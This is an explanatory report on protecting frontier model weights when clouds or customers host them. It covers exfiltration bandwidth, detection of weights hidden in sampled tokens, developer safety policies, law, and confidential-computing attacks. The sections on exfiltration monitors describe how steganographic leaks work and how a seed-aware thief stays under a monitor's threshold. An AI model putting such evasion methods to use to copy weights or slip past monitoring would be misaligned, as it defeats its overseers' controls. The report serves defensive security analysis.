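The design centres on a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building that contains every machine with direct access to the weights. Hardware at its boundary limits how much data can leave. People have to carry anything larger out by hand on encrypted disks.

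The draft does not discuss shared commercial clouds, but its rules would be hard for them to meet. The protected network must have no external connections and no publicly accessible parts, so nobody could sell API access from it. Under those rules, no model on Bedrock, Foundry or a developer's own public API could be at SL5.

A cloud company could still host a developer's internal research, but it would have to disconnect the site from the control plane that runs the rest of its cloud and have its own software tested and signed before using it near the weights. Its technicians would need the highest clearance or a constant escort. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to isolate shared power and cooling. Depending on the answers, the developer might in effect be renting a private building.

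RAND had been less strict, exempting production use from full isolation and calling for research into special devices that would let developers serve customers at SL5. The new draft's stricter rule makes sense for the main case it addresses, a model that is worth more inside the company than on sale. The rule doesn't help a developer that wants to sell its best model and also keep it from the most capable states.

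### How fast can a terabyte leave?

Model weights are much larger than passwords or customer records, which helps the defender because they take longer to transfer. For example, a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Transferring them over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours, so an intruder could finish overnight.

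Suppose the server can send out only tokens. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 131,000 carries at most 17 bits, because 17 binary digits can distinguish 131,072 possibilities. A server that emits a billion tokens a day therefore sends at most 17 billion bits, or about 2.1 gigabytes (GB). Sending 1 TB at that rate takes about 470 days, even if every token carries stolen data and customers therefore receive gibberish instead of answers.

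That figure shrinks quickly if the thief controls more servers, because each can send a different part of the file. The theft takes 47 days with ten servers, less than five days with a hundred, and about eleven hours with a thousand. A flaw in the management software could plausibly give a thief control of a thousand servers at once.

The thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often work well with each weight shrunk to four bits, which would halve the file in this example. Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token, so even a quarter of the file might be dangerous. RAND advised defenders to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take 47 days with one server and about eleven hours with a hundred.

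Much tighter limits are possible where people don't need much output. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggested a machine that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 GB a year, so copying out 1 TB would take about 285 years. A host with paying customers can't set the limit that low, because it has to allow all the traffic those customers generate. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

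If outbound traffic is limited per server, a thief can send out more data by taking over more servers. A limit on the whole building, as in the SL5 draft, prevents this, but a busy commercial site may need to send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from physically removing a disk.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

A careful thief would hide the weights in sensible answers to customers. At most points in a sentence, a model could reasonably continue with any of several tokens, and the software normally picks one using random numbers. An intruder who controls that choice can use it to encode data. For example, picking "large" might stand for a 1 and "big" for a 0. Each answer can then carry a small piece of the weights to the customer, who may be the thief's accomplice.

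Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed detecting stolen weights hidden in a model's answers by rerunning the model on a second, trusted server. The model picks tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The trusted server takes the same prompt and seed and checks whether it would have picked the same tokens. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the trusted server already has the whole answer and can process all of it at once.

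Honest servers don't always produce the same tokens, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues allowed for this noise by estimating how likely each token was to come from an honest server. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, their method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In their example, a site with 1,000 GB of traffic a day could leak a 1 TB model in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it.

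Those extra months help only if someone investigates in the meantime, or if the model loses its value before the thief has all of its weights. The method also assumes that the intruder's best option is to send the weights out through the model's answers, and it can't detect a copy sent over another network connection.

A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested the 2025 rule, which judges tokens one at a time, on four open models. It raised an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. Against a thief who did not know the seed, the rule never detected the theft in runs of 250 answers, but it raised an alarm on every run of honest traffic. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine results over time, so this tested only one way to use the rule. Still, the results suggest that the rule isn't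 ready to run unattended.

Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It looks for mismatches where the two leading tokens were not close to tied, since rounding rarely explains those. First they measure how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 5.5, and a clean one halves it. If exactly 10% of honest answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't tend to raise the score. If an intruder makes half the answers suspicious, each pair of answers multiplies the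 score by 2.75 on average, and it passes 200 after about eleven answers.

The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close to tied", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. That guarantee holds only while the prompts and serving software resemble those used to measure the honest rate, so a host that changes its software may have to measure the rate again.

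In tests, the monitor always caught a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can tell which tokens are nearly tied and hide data only there. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such a thief sent about 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection in every run of 250 answers. On Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, the monitor always caught a slightly slower leak.

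At 0.03 bits per token, the server in the earlier example would need about 730 years to send 1 TB, and a thousand servers would need about nine months. That is slow enough to make stealing the whole file unattractive. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens, and a thief might use it to decrypt a copy of the weights stored elsewhere. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

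Both studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial ones. A host would also have to decide who runs the checking server, which needs the prompts, the seeds and the weights. Anthropic has all three for the services it operates, but it never sees the prompts on Bedrock, so AWS would have to check its own machines there. The checking server would have to be well separated from the servers it checks, or an intruder could take over both. It would also hold another copy of the weights.

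## Do developers' security promises and the law cover the clouds that host their models?

When another company runs a copy of a developer's model, that company has to do much of the work to protect the weights, even if the developer has promised to do so. Most of these promises appear in voluntary safety frameworks, in which developers explain what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted eleven frameworks that deal with weight security. Amazon and Microsoft also have frameworks, but a company's promise about the models it trains offers little assurance about another developer's model that it hosts.

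### What Anthropic promises, and against whom

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in early December. In it, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections combine filters against misuse with security for the weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

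For weights, the aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic included cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies among those attackers. It excluded:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new attack methods or by recruiting an insider;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to exploit previously unknown software flaws;
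- "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

This is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, but it excludes the insiders who could do the most damage. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole adopt roughly SL4 for models that could stand in for the few experts able to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, but says it can't commit to this alone.

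Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its security plans are now in a separate roadmap of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

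The rewrite also removed the 2025 policy's requirement that Anthropic document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment. The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 requires the employee responsible for the policy to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. Anthropic may well impose strict security terms on its hosts, but the policy doesn't specify any.

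The February report lists ten notable security controls, and many of them protect against attacks through Anthropic's own staff. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff log in with hardware keys, and only approved software runs on their laptops. These measures would do little against an attacker who already works for the host. Limits on outgoing traffic and on where weights may be stored could help on machines that Anthropic rents and runs. On Bedrock, AWS would have to apply its own versions of these limits.

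According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. Anthropic doesn't publicly rank its hosts by security. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways to get at a model's abilities, such as distillation.

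In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines. It said these matter more now that it is building its own data centres and running more "bare-metal" machines, which come without a cloud provider's usual layer of software. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but the details are not public. It also warned that it could not guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

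### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security to two levels of capability. A model that reaches "High" needs matching security controls. If a model were on course for "Critical", OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out which controls would be enough. The framework describes types of controls, such as restricted access and independent audits, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't list attackers that fall outside the scope of its controls.

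The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argues that strong security at one company achieves much less if others don't adopt it.

Neither framework has a separate rule for copies that a partner runs. A reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI requires Microsoft and AWS to meet the standard it sets for itself, or how Google would apply SL2 to a copy of Gemini in a customer's own building.

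### Are a host's staff "insiders"?

In November 2025, Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued on the forum LessWrong that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. The argument concerned version 2.2 of the policy:

1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
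2. Claude is on sale in many of those companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights. The team could then get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy to a different machine.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had themselves described what it would take to prevent this, and most of those measures were not standard practice.
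5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka did not think a theft of this kind was likely. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak replied on Twitter that such a theft would be a felony and that Microsoft had far more to lose than to gain. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case where executives took such a risk anyway. Either way, the policy promised protection against certain kinds of attackers, regardless of how motivated they were.

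Two Anthropic employees answered. One of them, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deploys its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He later added that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed Habryka's concern.

Holden Karnofsky also said at first that the May change put this threat out of scope, and argued that "insider" could naturally include people at partner companies. But he then explained that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, Anthropic meant to stop partner staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted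 its partners' security.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If the May change settles the matter, Anthropic never promised to stop a host's staff, but on Karnofsky's later reading, it promised to stop most of them and believes it can.

The policy's wording mostly supports Habryka on who counts as an insider. The list of attackers Anthropic meant to stop included "internal employees", which suggests that insiders are Anthropic's own staff. In explaining the May change, Anthropic wrote that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not much affect the risk. That reasoning makes sense for one company's staff, but less so for the staff of several of the world's largest cloud providers. Habryka guessed that counting everyone at the hosts with access to the relevant systems would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky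 replied that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside.

However, the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to *systems* that process the weights, and a host's technicians can have that access without being allowed to see the weights. If these technicians count as insiders at all, the definition excludes more of them than Karnofsky intended. He said he didn't know why the policy was worded that way.

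The factual steps in Habryka's argument are weaker. A model can be on sale in a region without its weights being there, since a cloud can send requests elsewhere. Habryka inferred from the announcement of Claude in Microsoft Foundry that the weights were going to Microsoft's data centres, but at that time Foundry ran Claude only on Anthropic's infrastructure. One commenter objected that AWS designs its hardware so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka doubted that any current data centre could withstand a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware. Habryka therefore showed that the promise was badly worded, but not that Anthropic had broken it.

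Another commenter raised a problem that applies even if every host is honest. Anthropic promises to stop criminals, who often break in by taking over an insider's account. If it has weak defences against people with access to the weights, it may also have weak defences against criminals who have stolen those people's credentials.

In the same thread, Habryka suggested three fixes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major compute providers, a word other than "insider", or at least a clear definition. Karnofsky said he would push for clarification. The February 2026 risk report kept the term "sophisticated insiders" and the definition based on access to systems, but it did not specify whether the term covers a host's staff.

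### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

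A company that only hosts someone else's model has no duties under this law. Google trains models large enough to be covered, and Amazon and Microsoft may too, but each company's framework has to cover only its own models. The developer's duty could still apply to a copy of Claude on Bedrock, since an AWS engineer who copied the model without permission would be an outsider making an unauthorised transfer.

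Whether the legal duty covers the copies that clouds host depends on what "unreleased" weights are, which the law doesn't define. The sensible reading is that weights are unreleased until anyone can download them, so Claude's count as unreleased. If the term covered only the weights of models not yet on sale, the duty would exclude nearly every copy that a cloud sells access to.

SB 53 requires little disclosure about theft. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. If someone copied a model from a cloud host and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report it as a critical safety incident. Developers may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security. Anthropic handles these duties outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It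 published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act binds large developers but not their hosts. The state's governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to the California law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

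The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". That would seem to include a host's data centre, though the duty still falls on the developer.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, each developer must state which attackers it aims to stop, and these must include insiders. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders may therefore be hard to defend in Europe, though the code gives developers some say in how much protection a model needs.

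The code also calls for developers to keep a register of every device and location where weights are stored, and to maintain their security measures until they publish the weights or securely delete them. That avoids the ambiguity in California's law. But a developer can keep a complete register only if it knows where all the copies are. For Bedrock, Anthropic would need AWS to supply that information and keep it up to date.

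Developers must report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it. If a host discovers the theft first, the developer can report it only after the host tells it, so the host's contract can also affect how soon the AI Office finds out. Most of what developers disclose under the code goes to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries where they are needed to deal with the risks.

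In Europe, the NIS2 directive requires cloud companies themselves to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents, but these are general rules for important digital services and do not set a standard for model weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an older proposal, would have covered hosts directly by making better protection of models a condition of government contracts for both AI companies and cloud providers. Anthropic expected this to work much like a general regulation because American clouds supply much of the industry's infrastructure.

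### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months. The public version can omit details about the organisations Anthropic works with, or anything a contract requires it to keep secret, and either exception could cover a cloud host. In the August report, as ai.rud.is noted, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten security controls without identifying which six. Readers can therefore tell that most of the controls have known weaknesses, but not whether any of them involve a cloud provider.

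Outside reviewers may see nearly everything, but Anthropic must commission a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that readers can't judge the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. The policy requires reviewers to have experience testing models for dangerous abilities, but doesn't require them to have experience securing data centres or to inspect a host. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its security works.

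Ordinary security audits help somewhat. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which large clouds also use. Auditors check that a company has sensible controls and follows them, but passing doesn't prove that a host could stop a determined team of insiders from copying a particular set of weights.

More demanding tests can find problems that a company has missed. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor how its own staff use AI, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Nobody has published a comparable test of a copy of Claude or GPT on a cloud provider's machines.

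The public also relies on developers to report breaches at their partners. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave access to models including the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had reached the weights. It included the incident in its August risk report. The public might learn of a theft from a cloud host in the same way, but the host would first have to notice the theft and tell the developer. The contracts that would show whether the host must tell the developer, or whether the developer may inspect the host's security, are not public.

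## Can hardware stop the host from reading the weights?

A developer that can't inspect its host might prefer machines that keep the host out, which confidential computing aims to provide. It uses chip features that isolate data from the people who run the machine, even while the chips are computing with it. The protected part of the machine is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and debugging tools don't work inside it.

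### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for serving a model this way. They assume that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's operating system, network and storage. The weights reach the enclave in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a key service, a program that releases keys only under set rules.
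2. The host starts the enclave. As the enclave's software loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. This is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
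5. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The host's network carries this message, but only the enclave has the private key that opens it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts answering prompts.

Each step depends on something the developer has to trust. The encrypted file in step 1 is safe only while the key stays secret and the encryption is unbroken. A thief could copy the file today and read the weights years later if either protection fails.

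The approved software matters even more, because it handles the weights in readable form. Attestation identifies the program the enclave is running but doesn't show whether that program leaks the weights. The developer therefore has to read the source code and check that the finished program came from it, most reliably by having each party compile the code separately and compare the results. The developer must also remove versions from the approved list when someone finds a flaw in them. Otherwise an attacker can start a flawed version, get the key, and break in.

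The signature in step 3 is trustworthy only if its signing key stays secret. Anyone who extracts that key from the hardware can use an unprotected computer to sign a false statement.

The key service can run in three places. The host's own key service is the most convenient, but the host has physical access to it, and an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the rules and request the key. Running the key service on the developer's machines avoids both problems, but the developer must build it securely and connect it to the host over an outside network. The strictest option is to run it inside an enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, but it is hard to build because some enclaves have nowhere to store a key when they shut down.

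The key service, wherever it runs, is needed only when a machine loads the model. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline the rest of the time.

### Extending the protection to the accelerator

An enclave on the main processor does little to protect the weights if they then travel to the accelerator unencrypted, so recent Nvidia GPUs have their own protected mode. The main processor's enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them across. The GPU decrypts them in its own memory, switches off debugging and signs its own attestation statement. In a stricter version, only the GPU can get the key, and the main processor passes along data it can't decrypt.

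If an accelerator has no such mode, the host can attach it to the enclave so that no other software can reach it. The data then crosses the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

Large models also need protected connections between accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt those, along with the channel that carries commands from the main processor.

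### How much slower is a protected model?

This encryption takes time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the delay by running the same models with protection on and off, on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. The GPUs did their arithmetic at nearly full speed, and almost all the delay came from moving data and commands between chips.

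Each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens. That added about 2.3 milliseconds to a round that had taken 4.5 milliseconds, and output fell by a third. Bundling the commands and patching the software cut the loss on a single GPU to under 1%.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduces throughput, and better software can't entirely prevent this. Throughput for a model with 229 billion parameters fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The loss rose to about 14% when answers were short. Training throughput fell by 10 to 13%.

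*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports worse results on an older GPU in Google's cloud. A host would have needed about 18% more GPUs to handle the same traffic in protected mode with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 21% more with a 30-billion-parameter one. Users of the larger model also waited 28% longer for the first token. The study didn't identify the cause, so better software might recover part of the lost performance.

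A 3% loss means about 31 extra GPUs for every thousand, which is cheap for a company protecting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. However, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably wants confidential computing to look affordable. They also didn't measure models spread across several machines, where they expect protection to be harder. Neither study tested whether the protection keeps anyone out.

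### Mantle, where the host designs the hardware

AWS uses several of these ideas in Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine. AWS says the design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". Mantle's machines don't have the usual tools for logging in, such as remote shells and serial consoles. Staff manage them through automated systems and restricted interfaces, and only signed updates can run. The services that handle weights and prompts also produce attestation statements signed by the Nitro Trusted Platform Module (NitroTPM).

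Most of the protection against ordinary insiders probably comes from leaving out the login tools, and attestation makes it possible to check that nobody has put them back. AWS began offering the same kind of attestation to its cloud customers in September 2025. Before then, AWS acknowledged, customers could lock their own administrators out of a machine but could not verify that a given machine was set up that way.

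AWS's promise is mainly about customers' data, but staff who can't log in can't easily copy the weights either. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* also says that Mantle launched with "protection for model weights". But AWS doesn't say in either description who checks the attestation before a machine loads the weights, or who holds the key that decrypts them. If AWS does both, the developer has no say in when its weights are decrypted.

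AWS also designs the Nitro hardware, runs it and vouches for the signatures. AWS's own security team can therefore use a NitroTPM statement to check that a machine is running approved software, and to catch an engineer who has tampered with it. The statement is much weaker evidence for Anthropic or OpenAI, because they have to trust that AWS as a company is honest. If AWS's leadership decided to take the weights, its engineers could change the hardware or sign a false statement, and the signature would still look valid.

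A signature from Intel or Nvidia is better evidence about a cloud company, because the company would need the chipmaker's help or a flaw in the chip to forge it. Google would have the same problem as AWS if it vouched for its own TPUs.

AWS has tried to address this with outside reviews and a formal proof. NCC Group reviewed Nitro in 2023, and in 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which comes with a proof that it keeps virtual machines apart. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* presents this as formal verification of the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Such a proof can rule out many accidental bugs, but it can't show that a particular machine in a data centre is running the verified software, so the developer still has to take AWS's word for that.

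A developer could insist on running the key service itself. The developer would then have a record of every request and could refuse to release a key to a machine it didn't recognise. That would make it harder for the host to copy the weights secretly, but the host could still obtain the key with a convincing false statement.

### Attacks with a circuit board

Most other clouds rely on Intel's or AMD's protection for the main processor. The current versions, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects individual programs. All three encrypt main memory. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken them with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor.

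Two attacks from autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and worked on the newer DDR5. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explained that the encryption they attacked always turns the same data at the same memory location into the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they stand for. Earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment for this at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Their attack also required control of the machine's operating system.

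With this equipment they extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine, which let them sign statements for enclaves that didn't exist. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected GPUs while running a model without protection, by presenting another computer's statement as their own.

An extracted attestation key is a serious problem for weights because the thief doesn't have to attack the machine that runs the model. The thief could copy the encrypted weights from cloud storage and extract an attestation key from a similar server bought second-hand. An ordinary computer could then send the key service a statement with a valid signature and the right fingerprint. If the service checks nothing else, it sends back the decryption key, and the thief can decrypt the whole file. Limits on outgoing data would help only if they also covered the storage that holds the encrypted file.

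The chipmakers declined to treat these attacks as flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel had responded to the two earlier attacks by saying that its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against replaying old data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it couldn't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD gave a similar answer to researchers who had attacked SEV-SNP with physical access to the motherboard, saying in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no fix because the attack fell outside its published threat model.

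That position is reasonable if a trustworthy host guards the building, but it's much less useful to a developer that wants protection from the host itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's requirements for an SL4 enclave include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their standard processors don't provide it.

### What changed in 2026

The attacks became cheaper and more powerful. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a $159 device that someone can install on a DDR5 server in minutes. An attacker who controls the host's software can then do the rest remotely. The device makes the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor reads an old value as if it were current. The old value still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

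De Meulemeester and colleagues used this on Intel TDX to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and put everything back. They also ran their own virtual machine with a forged fingerprint, and it passed attestation as if it were running trusted software. Intel's optional, stronger mode blocks the first attack but not the second, the one that could fool a key service.

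Another attack that month needed no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor can interfere with AMD SEV-SNP during startup and leave important memory protections off. The attacker can then read and change protected memory, or forge attestation. For a large cloud, this attack is a greater concern than an interposer, because an intruder in the cloud's management system might control the hypervisors on thousands of machines.

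A chipmaker can often block a software attack with an update, but the update may come too late if a secret has already leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's older-generation Milan processors.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Intel SGX, including its attestation keys |
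| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a DDR5 server and control of its operating system | Intel's attestation keys, and secrets inside an AMD protected machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access to a DDR5 server and control of its software | Memory protection on Intel and AMD, and Intel TDX attestation |
| *Mior* (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Memory protection and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |

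Defenders have started to check where a machine is as well as what it is running. Attestation alone doesn't show the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol for connecting securely to an enclave. An attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

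Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only machines in known, secure data centres, or only processors on a list. For protecting weights, the list looks like the best available improvement. A thief could no longer get the weights using a second-hand server, and would have to tamper with a listed machine behind the host's guards and cameras. The list wouldn't stop the host's own technicians, who are already inside the data centre.

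New hardware may eventually help more. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX and add "trusted I/O", or protected connections to other devices. That could make it easier to extend the protection to accelerators, but the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks broke TDX too.

### When the customer has the machine

When Gemini runs on Google Distributed Cloud, the customer houses the machines, so Google needs to protect the weights from the customer. Shirodkar (2025) explained in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that customers can buy the Nvidia Blackwell machines from Google or from another seller. Some customers may therefore own the hardware before Google's model is installed on it.

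Google and Nvidia promote confidential computing here mostly as a way to protect the customer. Nvidia says it keeps prompts and fine-tuning data hidden even from whoever operates the equipment. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* notes that it also lets model owners guard against unauthorised access and tampering.

Google's announcement doesn't explain how the weights get decrypted, but the reference design shows the difficulties. If a government ministry ran the air-gapped version, for example, the encrypted weights would arrive on a disk. The machine would start its enclave and produce an attestation statement, but it couldn't send the statement to Google. Something inside the building, perhaps a sealed device or a second enclave, would have to check the statement and release the key. If someone found a flaw in the approved software,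 that version would stay on the approved list until the ministry let in an update.

The ministry's technicians could also install an interposer over a weekend, and if the first attempt broke the server, they could try again on another. Checking the machine's location wouldn't help, because the machine would be where it is supposed to be. A list of approved processors would stop the ministry from using the key on other computers, but it wouldn't protect the approved machine, which is the one the ministry would attack. DDRop also requires control of the host software, so an installation that Google or a partner operates may be somewhat safer than one the customer runs alone.

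Google is authorised to offer the air-gapped product for US Secret and Top Secret work. Buildings that handle such work should be good at keeping out thieves and foreign spies, but their guards work for the customer. If the customer wanted the weights, Google would rely mainly on its contract and the customer's fear of getting caught. That may be enough when the customer is a bank, but a foreign intelligence service would be harder to deter or sue.

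### Which attackers does it stop?

Confidential computing works best against curious employees. An administrator who can log in to the host's machines, or who finds a copy of the model in storage, sees only encrypted data. Reading the weights would take specialist skills and sabotage, and most people with routine access lack the skills or wouldn't attempt the sabotage.

It should also stop most intruders who break into a cloud's management system from copying the model out of a server's memory, even with stolen administrator rights, provided that they can't reach the key service. *Mior* is an important exception. A host that uses AMD's protection needs to install fixes quickly, and the developer's key service should refuse machines without them.

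Hardware doesn't reliably stop someone who has physical access to the machine and also controls its software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, people who tamper with equipment during delivery, and authorities that compel a host to give them access as examples. The team that Habryka imagined, acting on an executive's orders, would also have both kinds of access. It would still have to plant a device, alter the software and get past the key service without anyone reporting it, which is much harder than copying a file. If the host also designed the hardware, the team might not need the device.

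An enclave also doesn't protect the weights from an intruder who exploits a bug in the approved inference software. The intruder is then inside the protected area, where the weights are readable, and could send them out hidden in the model's answers. The developer's own copies may also lack this protection, because researchers train and study models with unencrypted weights on many machines.

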